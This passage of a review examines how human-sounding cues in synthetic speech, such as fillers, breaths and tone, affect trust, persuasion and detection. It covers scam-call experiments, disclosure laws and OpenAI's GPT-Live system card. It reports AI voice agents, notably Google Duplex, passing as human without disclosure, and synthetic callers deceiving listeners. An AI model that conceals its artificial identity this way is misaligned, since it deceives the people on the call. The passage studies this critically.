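*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing vocal cues. It reports five randomised field experiments, with 123,946 sales calls by chatbots, that varied the voice's emotional tone, its apparent age and gender, and whether it phrased its pitch as a statement or a question. Gentle and stern tones both persuaded more customers than a flirtatious one, and statements worked better than questions. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. The results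 also varied with the customer's gender, product price, city size and day of the week. Prosody can therefore affect what people do on a real call, but a developer could not tell from these experiments which tone to use for another product, and none of them varied hesitation.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision from the interview and a standardised test. Interviews by AI led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise. Applicants evidently gave the AI answers that recruiters could use. But an applicant has a strong reason to cooperate with any interviewer, unlike a borrower who is avoiding a payment. The experiment also replaced the whole interviewer,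 so the voice may have had little to do with the result.

### Putting money on a voice

Laboratory games can measure trust with fewer differences between the speakers. Torre, Goslin and colleagues (2018), in *Trust in artificial voices*, used the investment game, in which a player decides how much money to risk on a partner. At the start of each round the player receives £8 and invests some amount, *x*. The experimenter triples it, and the partner returns an amount, *y*, between nothing and 3*x*. The player finishes the round with

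8 − x + y

pounds. A player who invests £6 gives the partner £18 to divide. If the partner returns £9, the player ends with £11. If the partner returns £3, the player ends with £5 and would have done better to invest nothing. The amount invested is the measure of trust.

Torre and colleagues programmed a computer partner to be either generous, always returning more than the player had put in, or mean, always returning less. Before each decision, the player heard a recorded sentence from the partner. In the first experiment, 44 British people played two games of 20 rounds. The partner spoke with either a standard southern English accent, which earlier research had linked with high trust, or a Liverpool accent, linked with low trust.

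| Partner's accent | Average investment, generous partner | Average investment, mean partner |
|---|---|---|
| Southern English | £6.34 | £2.14 |
| Liverpool | £5.30 | £3.06 |

The partner's behavior affected investments much more than its accent did. Players invested about £3.20 more with the generous partner than with the mean one, while the accent changed investments by about £1. The accent also had opposite effects on investments with the two partners. Torre and colleagues call this a congruency effect, in which people reward a partner whose conduct confirms their first impression and punish one that sounded trustworthy and then cheated them.

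The figures can also be read as a measure of calibrated trust. With the southern voice, players invested £4.20 more when the partner deserved it than when it did not, compared with £2.24 more with the Liverpool voice. A second experiment, with 108 people and female speakers, found the same pattern with a Birmingham accent (£2.76 for the southern voice and £1.90 for the Birmingham one). A voice that made a good first impression did not leave players gullible, at least when each round quickly showed them what their partner was like, which is feedback that someone who calls an agent only once does not get.

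These two experiments varied accent, and the first used only one speaker per accent, so players may have been responding to the individual man rather than his accent. The third experiment came closer to testing prosody. 120 people played a game with a small humanoid robot that spoke in either a woman's natural voice or an altered version of the same recordings. The researchers flattened the pitch of each sentence to the speaker's average and added a filter that made the voice sound robotic.

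The flat, robotic voice did not reduce players' trust in the robot. When the robot was generous, players invested slightly more with the robotic voice, though the difference fell just short of significance. When it was mean, investments recovered somewhat in the second half of the game, when players invested more with the natural voice. The congruency explanation requires players to have found the robotic voice more trustworthy at first, but listeners in Kühne and colleagues' study two years later reported the opposite about synthetic speech. Perhaps a robotic voice suits a robot. Because the pitch and the filter changed together, the experiment can't show the effect of flat pitch alone.

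The game measures willingness to depend on the partner, so it captures trust better than a questionnaire does. It does not measure compliance, because the partner cannot make a request that the player might want to refuse. The stakes were probably also modest, since forty rounds at £8 come to £320 and players are unlikely to have been paid that much.

### Persuasion by voice and by text

A voice agent may also change what people believe before it asks them to do anything. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the model took the opposite side. After four exchanges, participants rated the claim again, and the researchers measured how far the ratings had moved in the model's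 direction.

Most participants typed, but 24 could speak to the model and heard its replies in a synthetic voice. Their opinions moved significantly further than those of a control group who discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002). The researchers' totals imply that this control group had only nine people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The result shows that a model can persuade people aloud, but it does not show that the voice contributed. Moore and colleagues tested the spoken conversations against the control group but reported no test against the 32 people who discussed the same kind of claim in writing. Participants in the audio group also saw a transcript on screen, so reading it could have persuaded them. *The Sound of Persuasion* cannot show whether the voice contributed either, because everyone in that experiment heard a voice.

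Studies by Voorveld et al. and Cohn et al. compared voice with text more directly, but they measured opinions and stated intentions and did not ask anyone to act. It is therefore still unknown whether people are more likely to pay, sign up or disclose something when an AI makes the same request aloud rather than in text. An "um" would account for only part of any difference.

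## Scam calls and the cues taken for a human voice

Scam callers ask for things people should refuse to give, such as a card number or a PIN. If hesitations and breaths help a synthetic voice pass for a person, they could do far more harm on a scam call than in an offer of freight work. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this concern, whether listeners can tell an AI scam caller from a human one.

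Researchers wrote scripts for four calls, supposedly from a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a television game show. Each script included fillers such as "uh" and "um", and some had repetitions such as "This will this will help us". A synthetic voice and a person each delivered every script twice, once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips. Twenty-two Americans recruited online labelled each clip as AI, human or unsure, rated their confidence and gave their reasons.

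Listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

Bhatti and colleagues conclude that listeners did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would also average 37.5%. The votes they publish for each clip imply that listeners were unsure in 11% to 20% of their judgements. When listeners did choose, they were right 42% to 47% of the time, not far from guessing.

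### Separating skill from suspicion

A percentage of correct answers also mixes how well listeners hear a difference with how ready they are to answer "AI". Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate, *H*, which is the share of AI clips that a listener calls AI, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of human clips that the listener wrongly calls AI. The listener's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

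d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose a listener suspects nearly everyone and labels 84% of both AI and human clips "AI". This listener's d′, the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, is 1 − 1 = 0. Another listener with the same hit rate who mislabels only 16% of human clips has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

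Bhatti and colleagues' listeners had an average d′ of about zero. This is better evidence that they could not tell the voices apart than the 37.5% figure is, but it comes from only four voices. The two synthetic voices, Michael and Matt, came from the commercial TTS service Play.ht, and two American men recorded the human clips. Michael and the first man read the bank and game-show scripts, while Matt and the second man read the other two. The table shows the most common answer for each speaker's four clips.

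| Speaker | Mostly "human" | Mostly "AI" | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael (synthetic) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Matt (synthetic) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First man | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second man | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Matt and the second man fooled listeners about half the time, so listeners' tendency to get the answer backwards comes from the other pair. It could reflect one unusually convincing synthetic voice and one man who sounded stiff when reading from a script. Girard and colleagues also found that voices from the same TTS system can differ widely, which is another reason not to generalise from two of them.

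### What listeners took as proof of a person

The researchers sorted listeners' reasons into 315 coded remarks. Of these, 112 concerned interruptions in the speech, including filler words (28), hesitations (22), pauses (19) and breathing sounds (14). Listeners overwhelmingly treated such interruptions as signs of a person, and took very smooth or monotonous speech as a sign of AI. One wrote, "He faltered in the speech at least once." This listener relied on the cue even though they also remarked that breathing and background noises could be added to AI speech to trick people.

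*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) also reports that participants usually associated filler words, stutters, pauses and breaths at the expected moments with genuine speech.

The reasons people give for a judgement may not be what led them to it. The human and AI versions had the same scripted fillers, and listeners took most of the human recordings for AI, so an "um" was not enough to make a speaker seem human. One listener called a human recording "monotone and too flawless", although its script contained hesitations.

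Listeners may have formed an impression from the speaker's tone or rhythm and then mentioned the "um" to justify it. Or a filler may suggest a person only when it sounds spontaneous, which is hard for someone reading "uh" from a page. The researchers would have needed clips without fillers to find out whether fillers made listeners more likely to answer "human". The effect of breathing is even harder to assess, because the researchers added breathing to the AI clips only where the software allowed.

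Listeners were often confident when they were wrong. Nearly half were "very confident" in at least five of their 16 judgements. The nine who had done cybersecurity training misjudged an average of 9.6 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

### Larger tests of telling voices apart

Larger experiments suggest that people can hear some difference, though not reliably. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played genuine and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted the synthetic speech 73% of the time. They did equally well in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped only slightly. Bhatti and colleagues cite this experiment as showing accuracy near chance, which understates how well the listeners did.

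At the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025), in *Attractive synthetic voices*, had 75 Americans listen to four actors and four synthetic voices. All eight said "Kids are talking by the door" with four different emotions. Listeners correctly identified 85.6% of the human clips but only 55.2% of the synthetic ones. Their hit rate was therefore 0.552 and their false-alarm rate 1 − 0.856, or 0.144, which gives

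d′ = z(0.552) − z(0.144) = 0.13 − (−1.06) = 1.19

Listeners could hear a difference between human and synthetic voices, but when in doubt they tended to answer "human". A listener with the same ability to tell the voices apart (d′) but without that bias would be right about 72% of the time. Angry synthetic voices were the hardest to identify, perhaps because people still expect a machine to sound unemotional. Older listeners made more mistakes with both human and synthetic voices.

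The synthetic voices dated from December 2022, and newer ones are probably harder to spot. The researchers also cut the breaths from the start of the actors' recordings to match the synthetic clips, which removed a cue listeners might have used.

*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) reports a much lower accuracy of 8.3% on fully synthetic speech, but this measures how well 47 listeners marked the artificial parts of each clip. Of the 20 clips, five were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed the two. Software divided each clip into fifth-of-a-second windows and counted how many the listener had marked correctly. A listener who was sure that a whole ten-second clip was fake, but placed only one flag in it, would score about 5%. The result therefore doesn't mean that listeners believed 92% of the synthetic clips were real.

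Their average d′ was 0.43, which corresponds to about 59% correct for a listener with no bias toward either answer. But the same listeners rated the quality of fully synthetic speech 1.15 points lower than that of genuine speech on a five-point scale. Before Bruder and colleagues mentioned AI, their listeners were also less willing to interact with the synthetic voices than with the human ones (3.49 out of seven against 4.10). Listeners may therefore like a synthetic voice less without recognising it as synthetic. They could blame the recording, for instance, or dislike the speaker.

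Erscoi and Kinnunen also tested whether context affects detection. They warned some listeners about a malicious group and told others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. On about half of the trials, they labelled the clip as coming from "a verified source", whether or not it was genuine. Neither the warning nor the label reliably affected detection overall. But every listener was already searching for fake speech, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a label would affect someone who wasn't.

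In most tests of whether people can detect synthetic speech, listeners know they may hear it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites evidence that this knowledge affects their performance, as does audio quality. It concludes that people cannot reliably detect synthetic speech by ear alone under realistic conditions. People who answer the phone usually get no warning, so they probably make more mistakes on real calls than listeners do in these experiments.

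### Breath sounds in synthetic speech

Most experiments on synthetic breaths have tested whether they help people remember or understand speech, and hardly any have measured trust.

The earliest research on breaths in synthetic speech used a synthesiser that people found hard to understand. In *Let your synthesizer breathe*, Whalen and Hoequist (1993) added recorded human breaths to its sentences and asked people to write down what they heard. *Can you rustle up some attention?* (Sheffert, Whalen and Hoequist, 1993) reports that people transcribed sentences more accurately when a breath came first. But in a fuller account published in 1995, the three researchers found this benefit only when people heard 20 sentences with breaths in one block and 20 without in another. When they mixed the two kinds at random, breaths had no significant effect.

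Elmers, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Take a breath*, described those experiments and repeated the test with Amazon's much clearer text-to-speech software. Sixty-two people listened to 24 sentences and typed each one from memory. They typed 90.2% of the words correctly with no breath, 90.2% after a 0.3-second breath and 92.3% after a 0.6-second one, a small but statistically significant gain. Elmers thought the shorter breath sounded the most natural and the longer one abnormally long, so the breath that helped memory may have been less convincing. The longer breath may have drawn listeners' attention or given them more time to prepare.

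The benefit did not extend to synthetic lectures in *The Impact of Pause-Internal Phonetic Particles on Recall in Synthesized Lectures* (Elmers and Székely, 2023). In the study, 175 people listened to lectures about three minutes long and answered eight questions. One version included breaths, fillers and tongue clicks, another replaced these with silence, and a third had no pauses. Average scores did not differ significantly between versions. Listeners did worse on questions whose answers came straight after a pause than on the other questions (58% correct against 77%), but those questions may have been harder.

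Elmers and Székely told half of the listeners that the lecture audio was computer-generated and the other half that the lecturer had a poor microphone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they remembered overall. Among those told about the microphone, interest in the lecture averaged 2.24 out of five when it included breaths and hesitations, and 3.25 when all pauses were removed. If these listeners took the breaths as signs of a real lecturer, that did not make the lecture more engaging.

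Trouvain and Möbius (2013), in *Einatmungsgeräusche vor synthetisch erzeugten Sätzen*, tested whether people prefer synthetic speech with a faint breath before it. Elmers and colleagues report that most listeners had no preference. In *Frame-Wise Breath Detection with Self-Training* (2024), some of the breaths from an ordinary text-to-speech model were hoarse, and listeners rated the breaths as more natural when the researchers had marked the position of each breath in the training recordings. These ratings don't show whether callers trust a voice more when it breathes.

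In *Speech Breathing in Virtual Humans* (2019), Bernardet, Kang and colleagues showed 60 people videos of an animated character that spoke in a human or a synthetic voice, with or without audible breaths. Viewers rated whether the character behaved like a human and whether it "was trustable", among other qualities. Later researchers cite the experiment as showing that audible breathing makes a character seem more human and more trustworthy.

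The effect of breaths on the synthetic voice's human-likeness rating depended on how the character spoke. Breaths slightly lowered the rating when the character spoke casually (3.07 out of seven, against 3.29 without them) and slightly raised it when the character spoke formally (3.63 against 3.48). The choice of voice mattered far more, as the human voice averaged 5.29 and the synthetic one 3.37. Any effect on trust would also be measured by rating a character on a screen, with nothing at stake. None of these experiments asked listeners to act on what a breathing voice said, so they don't show how breathing affects reliance or compliance.

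### From a human voice to a card number

Bhatti and colleagues suggest that people who overestimate their ability to spot synthetic voices may be more vulnerable to scams. Their experiment did not test this, because listeners did not have to decide whether to give a caller anything. It is also unclear whether they heard a request at all, since the scripts in the paper's appendix include requests for card details and a PIN, but elsewhere the researchers report that the clips contained no requests for personal data.

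Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues in which automated callers obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates. The experiments did not measure whether people mistook the caller for a person, so they cannot show that such a mistake caused the disclosures.

Knowing that a caller is human does not establish that the caller works for the bank, and people have run telephone scams for decades. A synthetic voice does not necessarily arouse suspicion either. One of Bhatti and colleagues' listeners was sure, rightly or wrongly, that a clip was AI, but assumed that the bank was using it for customer service and seemed to accept the caller's story.

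Tu and colleagues found that people often went along with telephone scams despite expressing suspicion. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that listeners may similarly feel something is wrong with a synthetic voice but comply anyway. This remains a conjecture, because their listeners only marked and rated clips.

A scammer could still benefit in some cases if people mistake a machine for a person, since disclosing that the caller was a machine sharply reduced sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment, though not the freight drivers' interest in a load. People who would hang up on a machine may stay on the line with a human out of politeness, which gives the caller more time to persuade them. Fillers could contribute to this only if they make people more likely to believe that the caller is human, which the scam-call experiment did not establish.

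Human-sounding cues might also influence listeners without deceiving them. In LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI*, the researcher Schmitt argues that people apply habits from human conversation to any voice that sounds human, and may respond to a machine as they would to a person even when they know it is a machine. If so, testing whether listeners can identify an AI voice would miss part of the danger, because someone could identify the voice correctly and still feel rude refusing it.

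Believing a voice more plausibly leads a victim to comply when the scammer has copied the voice of someone the victim knows. A mother who thinks she is hearing her daughter has a reason to send money that she would not have for a stranger, however human the stranger sounds. Bhatti and colleagues used generic voices, so their results do not apply directly to such calls, where resemblance to the known person probably matters more than filler words such as "um".

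Bhatti and colleagues recommend that people stop judging callers by hesitations and emotion, and that telephone systems verify callers' identities instead. The person answering needs to know whether the call really comes from the bank, and verification addresses that. Unlike an audio watermark (a hidden signal that identifies speech as synthetic), it would also help against human scammers.

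## Google Duplex and the duty to disclose

A caller can mislead people about who is speaking without trying to steal their card numbers. In May 2018 Google presented Duplex, a system that phones businesses on a user's behalf, by playing recordings of its calls. Scientific American reports that the receptionist in a recording played by Google's chief executive had no idea she was speaking to an AI.

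Duplex could book a restaurant table or a hair appointment, or ask about holiday opening hours. Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that the system could talk only about narrow tasks like these, and only after thorough training on each. Speech recognition turned the receptionist's words into text, a neural network trained on anonymised phone calls produced a reply, and text-to-speech software read the reply aloud. If Duplex detected that it could not finish a task, it alerted a human operator.

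### Why Duplex said "um"

Quartz quotes several hesitations from the recordings. In the salon call, Duplex said, "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd," and then asked for a time "between 10am and, uh, 12pm". It also filled a gap with "Mm-hmm". In another recording it paused and said "um" while giving a phone number.

Leviathan and Matias gave practical reasons for the hesitations. Google produced part of the voice by joining separate units of sound, and the system inserted a "hmm" or "uh" where two units differed widely. During waits that Google had added, the system also used fillers to signal that it was still processing. Leviathan and Matias report that conversations with these disfluencies sounded more familiar and natural in user studies, but they give no figures.

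Duplex also hesitated because it sometimes had to reply quickly. People expect an instant answer to a simple "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster models that produced lower-confidence interpretations of speech. In extreme cases it skipped the main network and used a rough approximation, which cut the delay to less than a tenth of a second. Google usually paired these quick replies with more hesitant wording, as a person might speak after only half understanding.

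The receptionist therefore had no way to tell what an "uh" from Duplex meant. It was an accurate sign that the caller might have misunderstood her when it followed a rough approximation, but when it covered a join between two sounds, it was unrelated to what the system knew. Google's explanation also omits the "mm-hmm", which signals attention rather than delay.

### The objection and Google's reply

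The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained the day after the announcement that Google had its assistant pretend to be human without disclosing that it was a bot, while "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

She made two charges. The first, that Duplex did not identify itself, would apply equally to a perfectly fluent voice. The second was that the fillers helped the receptionist believe a person was calling, and that Google had added them for this purpose. Thomas King of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar point about intent in comments reprinted by The Canary (2018). He thought Google's experiments looked designed to deceive because they tested whether people could distinguish Duplex from a real person, rather than what the user's experience was like.

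Google's engineering reasons only partly rebut the charge that it intended to deceive. A system that had disclosed it was a machine would still need to cover delays, so using fillers doesn't prove that intent. But a voice that "sounds natural" may be pleasant to talk to or may pass for a person, and Google does not distinguish between the two in its explanation.

The recordings also don't show that the fillers fooled anyone. Google did not publish matching calls without them, and the receptionist may have assumed the caller was human because the voice was good and the request was ordinary. In Bhatti and colleagues' scam-call experiment, listeners often mistook human speakers for AI even when the speakers' scripts contained "uh" and "um". The receptionist probably lost nothing by taking the booking. Even so, the objection holds if one thinks people are entitled to know what they are talking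 to.

In their announcement, Leviathan and Matias promised transparency, but they described it as clarity about the purpose of the call. Two days later, Google said it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was appropriately identified. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, the company did not yet know how the disclosure would sound. Scott Huffman, a Google executive, suggested the wording "I'm the Google assistant and I'm calling for a client."

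Google then tested Duplex on a small scale, with selected users and real businesses. That June, Nick Fox, a Google vice president, said some businesses had hung up, but he did not say whether disclosure was the reason. After the launch, reporters who tried the service for *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* found that people made some of the calls. One restaurant got a human caller even though an earlier booking there had succeeded. A restaurant that heard "um" on a Duplex call after the launch might therefore have been listening to a person.

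### When the listener knows

Disclosure corrects a false belief about who is calling, but it does not explain the "um". A receptionist who knows she is talking to software may still take the hesitation as a sign that it has not understood her, and repeat the date more slowly.

Several experiments described earlier suggest that cues still affect people who know they are hearing a machine. Bellinghausen and colleagues' participants knew that a robot was speaking and still rated its answers as much less certain after "äh". Alexa's users knew they were talking to a machine and rated conversations with fillers higher. But these results are only ratings, and the Alexa comparison had flaws.

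Xu and colleagues' freight experiment provides evidence of how people behave. The table shows the percentage-point gain of the version with both fillers and interjections over the plain one, with and without disclosure.

| Gain from fillers and interjections | Drivers not told it was an AI | Drivers told it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Responded | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Showed intention to take the load | 13.3 | 14.2 |
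| Gave information | 8.6 | 10.4 |

The cues helped at least as much after disclosure as without it, so they probably did not work only by making people think the chatbot was human. With roughly 1,800 drivers in each group, differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison still cannot separate the effect of the "um" from that of the interjections, and some drivers may not have believed the disclosure. It would have helped to ask them afterwards whether they thought the caller was a person or a machine. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that disclosure cancels the effect of human-sounding speech, at least for a request this mild.

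### California's rules

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, has been in force since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so win a sale or a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

This law concerns identity only, and it probably would not have covered the Duplex recordings. It defines a bot as an automated online account, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), and a phone call does not obviously come from one. The content of Duplex's message was also true, because the purpose of the call really was to book an appointment. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August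 2025.

A newer California law, signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service chatbots. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for bills signed that year. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must clearly disclose, in the medium the chatbot uses, that the chatbot is artificial. On a phone call, that presumably means saying it aloud. Penalties reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue.

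Fillers and breaths matter under the law only because they may make a reasonable person more likely to be misled, which could create a duty to disclose. A business that discloses can still use them. The law protects customers, so it would not help a salon receptionist who receives a call from a customer's AI.

In California, before an automatically dialled call plays a recording, a live person must ask whether the recipient consents to hear it. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 2905 (2024)* (2024) records that this person must now also tell the recipient if the recording uses an artificial voice. The Vermont Legislature's bill *H.829* (2026) proposes the same. Neither measure distinguishes a flat artificial voice from one that hesitates.

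### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule is broader. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation that came into force in July postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but did not postpone this duty. The regulation also gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output, including synthetic audio, but a person on the phone cannot hear such a mark. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

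The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to cases much like Duplex. An agent that makes bookings must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. On the phone, the Commission expects a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant." A distinctive tone alone is not enough. Neither is a vague reference to an "assistant", so the wording that Huffman suggested in 2018 may not be enough either.

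One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, and another disclosure whenever someone asks or seems confused about what the system is. These guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under Article 50, providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is already obvious. The European Commission lists vocal tone among the relevant factors, contrasting a robot voice with a genuinely human-sounding one. A developer who adds "um" and breathing therefore has a weaker claim to this exception, but Article 50 does not require the developer to remove them.

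The Commission wants disclosure to do more than tell people they are talking to an AI. It should also help them avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust in what the system tells them. The freight experiment suggests that a notice may leave much of a voice's influence in place. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the loads were worth taking, however, so we can't tell whether the drivers relied on the voice too much.

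Researchers can still study the question without disclosure. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. A company that tests fillers on its live customer service line would not qualify for the exemption.

### US rules on AI-generated calls

Federal law in the United States regulates consent more than disclosure. According to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), it bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice, however human it sounds, counts as an "artificial" voice under this law. Softcery's *US Voice AI Regulations 2026* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, puts the damages at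 $500 to $1,500 per call.

The FCC (2024) then proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them, including a disclosure during the call. According to Softcery, the proposal was still not final in May 2026. In December 2025, senators proposed the QUIET Act, which would extend the term "robocall" to any call that uses an artificial voice (Deseret News, 2025).

In October 2026 the FCC was considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial voices. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach more voters, and in more languages. Critics pointed to a 2024 robocall that used a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Some laws against deceiving voters would still apply if the FCC agreed, but Swenson quotes an elections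 specialist who expected campaigns to use the technology deceptively.

### Bills on human-like features

Many recent bills address AI that behaves like a person, but they mostly cover what it claims to be or feel. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, count 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Their category for "humanized" systems covers restrictions on chatbots that mimic human behaviour, for example by fostering emotional attachment or simulating loneliness. A model law from the campaign group Public Citizen similarly defines human-like features as simulated feelings, simulated relationships and nudges to return for company.

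New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to protect minors from such features. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), covers chatbots that communicate by sound and bars outputs suggesting to a minor that the chatbot is human or alive. It names no vocal cues, so a court might have to decide whether a sigh or an "um" suggests this. It also exempts chatbots limited to customer service.

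Elsewhere, human-likeness helps determine which systems a law covers. California's law on companion chatbots applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition does not list the features. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may cover some brands' voice agents on similar grounds, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. China's rules on anthropomorphic AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover sustained emotional interaction that simulates human personality, thinking and ways of communicating. None of these definitions would cover a single call to book a table.

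A Tennessee bill came closest to regulating delivery itself. According to LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026), the bill as introduced in December 2025 would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". Those words could cover a filler, a breath or the ordinary intonation that makes synthetic speech easy to follow. Disclosure would have been no defence under the clause as written. A critic in the National Law Review objected that the clause described the basic design of conversational AI. Before passing the bill in the spring of 2026, the legislature replaced the felony with a study of artificial intelligence, due by the end of January 2027.

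## ChatGPT's voice since GPT-Live

People who tap the voice button in ChatGPT already know they are talking to an AI, so a duty to disclose changes little for them. If its human sounds affect them, it is probably not because they mistake it for a person. Since 8 July 2026 the voice has come from GPT-Live, a pair of full-duplex models that OpenAI designed to make talking to ChatGPT feel like an ordinary conversation. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that the company sees the launch as a step towards making voice the main way people use AI.

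Unlike the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode it replaced, GPT-Live can say "mhmm" and wait when a user pauses halfway through a question. If the question needs a web search or long reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a larger text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and can keep talking until the result arrives.

The "hmm" during the wait therefore comes from GPT-Live, while the larger model works out the answer. The user would learn of any uncertainty in the answer only if the larger model included it in the result and GPT-Live passed it on.

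More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI. Dictation only turns the user's speech into text, so fewer people than that hear GPT-Live speak.

### What people preferred

OpenAI had people compare its two GPT-Live models with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They strongly preferred both to Advanced Voice Mode. The comparisons covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and how natural the conversation felt.

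These were real conversations, far longer than the two-second clips in some of the experiments on pitch. But OpenAI didn't report whether people trusted what the voice told them, or how often they accepted a wrong answer. GPT-Live also interrupted less than its predecessor and drew on a stronger model, and OpenAI had remastered its nine voices, so the preference can't be attributed to "mhmm" or any other single cue.

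GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two models, also scored higher than Advanced Voice Mode on tests of scientific reasoning and web search. If its answers are right more often, users have good reason to trust it somewhat more, though they still have to spot the wrong ones.

Later tests also focused on conversational skill. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than an earlier OpenAI voice model on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how well an agent handles the give and take of speech. It also quotes business customers. Speak, a language-teaching company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than turn-based systems had. Yelp's chief technology officer noticed that callers now spoke in fuller, more natural sentences, but this is a customer's testimonial, and better turn-taking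 alone could explain the change in callers' behavior.

### Emotional reliance in the system card

OpenAI tested the GPT-Live models for "emotional reliance", a risk related to trust that concerns unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, reports the scores, with higher scores being safer. One test used prompts from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations, and the other used prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech.

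| Model | Real users' prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Live-1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Advanced Voice Mode mini | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Both new models scored much higher than the ones they replaced on synthetic prompts. On real prompts, the mini version, which free users get by default, scored about the same as its predecessor, while GPT-Live-1 scored six points lower than the model it replaced.

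OpenAI calls this a slight regression that was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that nothing changed. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts. If there were 200 and the two models' results were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points either way, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of one.

GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance is a little more worrying given how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI built the test on real prompts around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not yet handled ideally, which should favour GPT-Live because the test concentrates on its predecessor's weak spots. Emotional reliance was still the only one of six categories in which GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the model it replaced. Its score on illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.97.

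The synthetic prompts also resemble ordinary use less than the real ones do. They present clear, deliberately constructed risks, and OpenAI warns that success on them may not carry over to real conversations. Real prompts tend to be more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who persist. Someone becoming dependent on a voice probably resembles the real cases more, so the 19-point gain should not simply cancel the six-point loss. But because OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both tests, neither score estimates how often ChatGPT encourages dependence in everyday use.

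### Words or sound?

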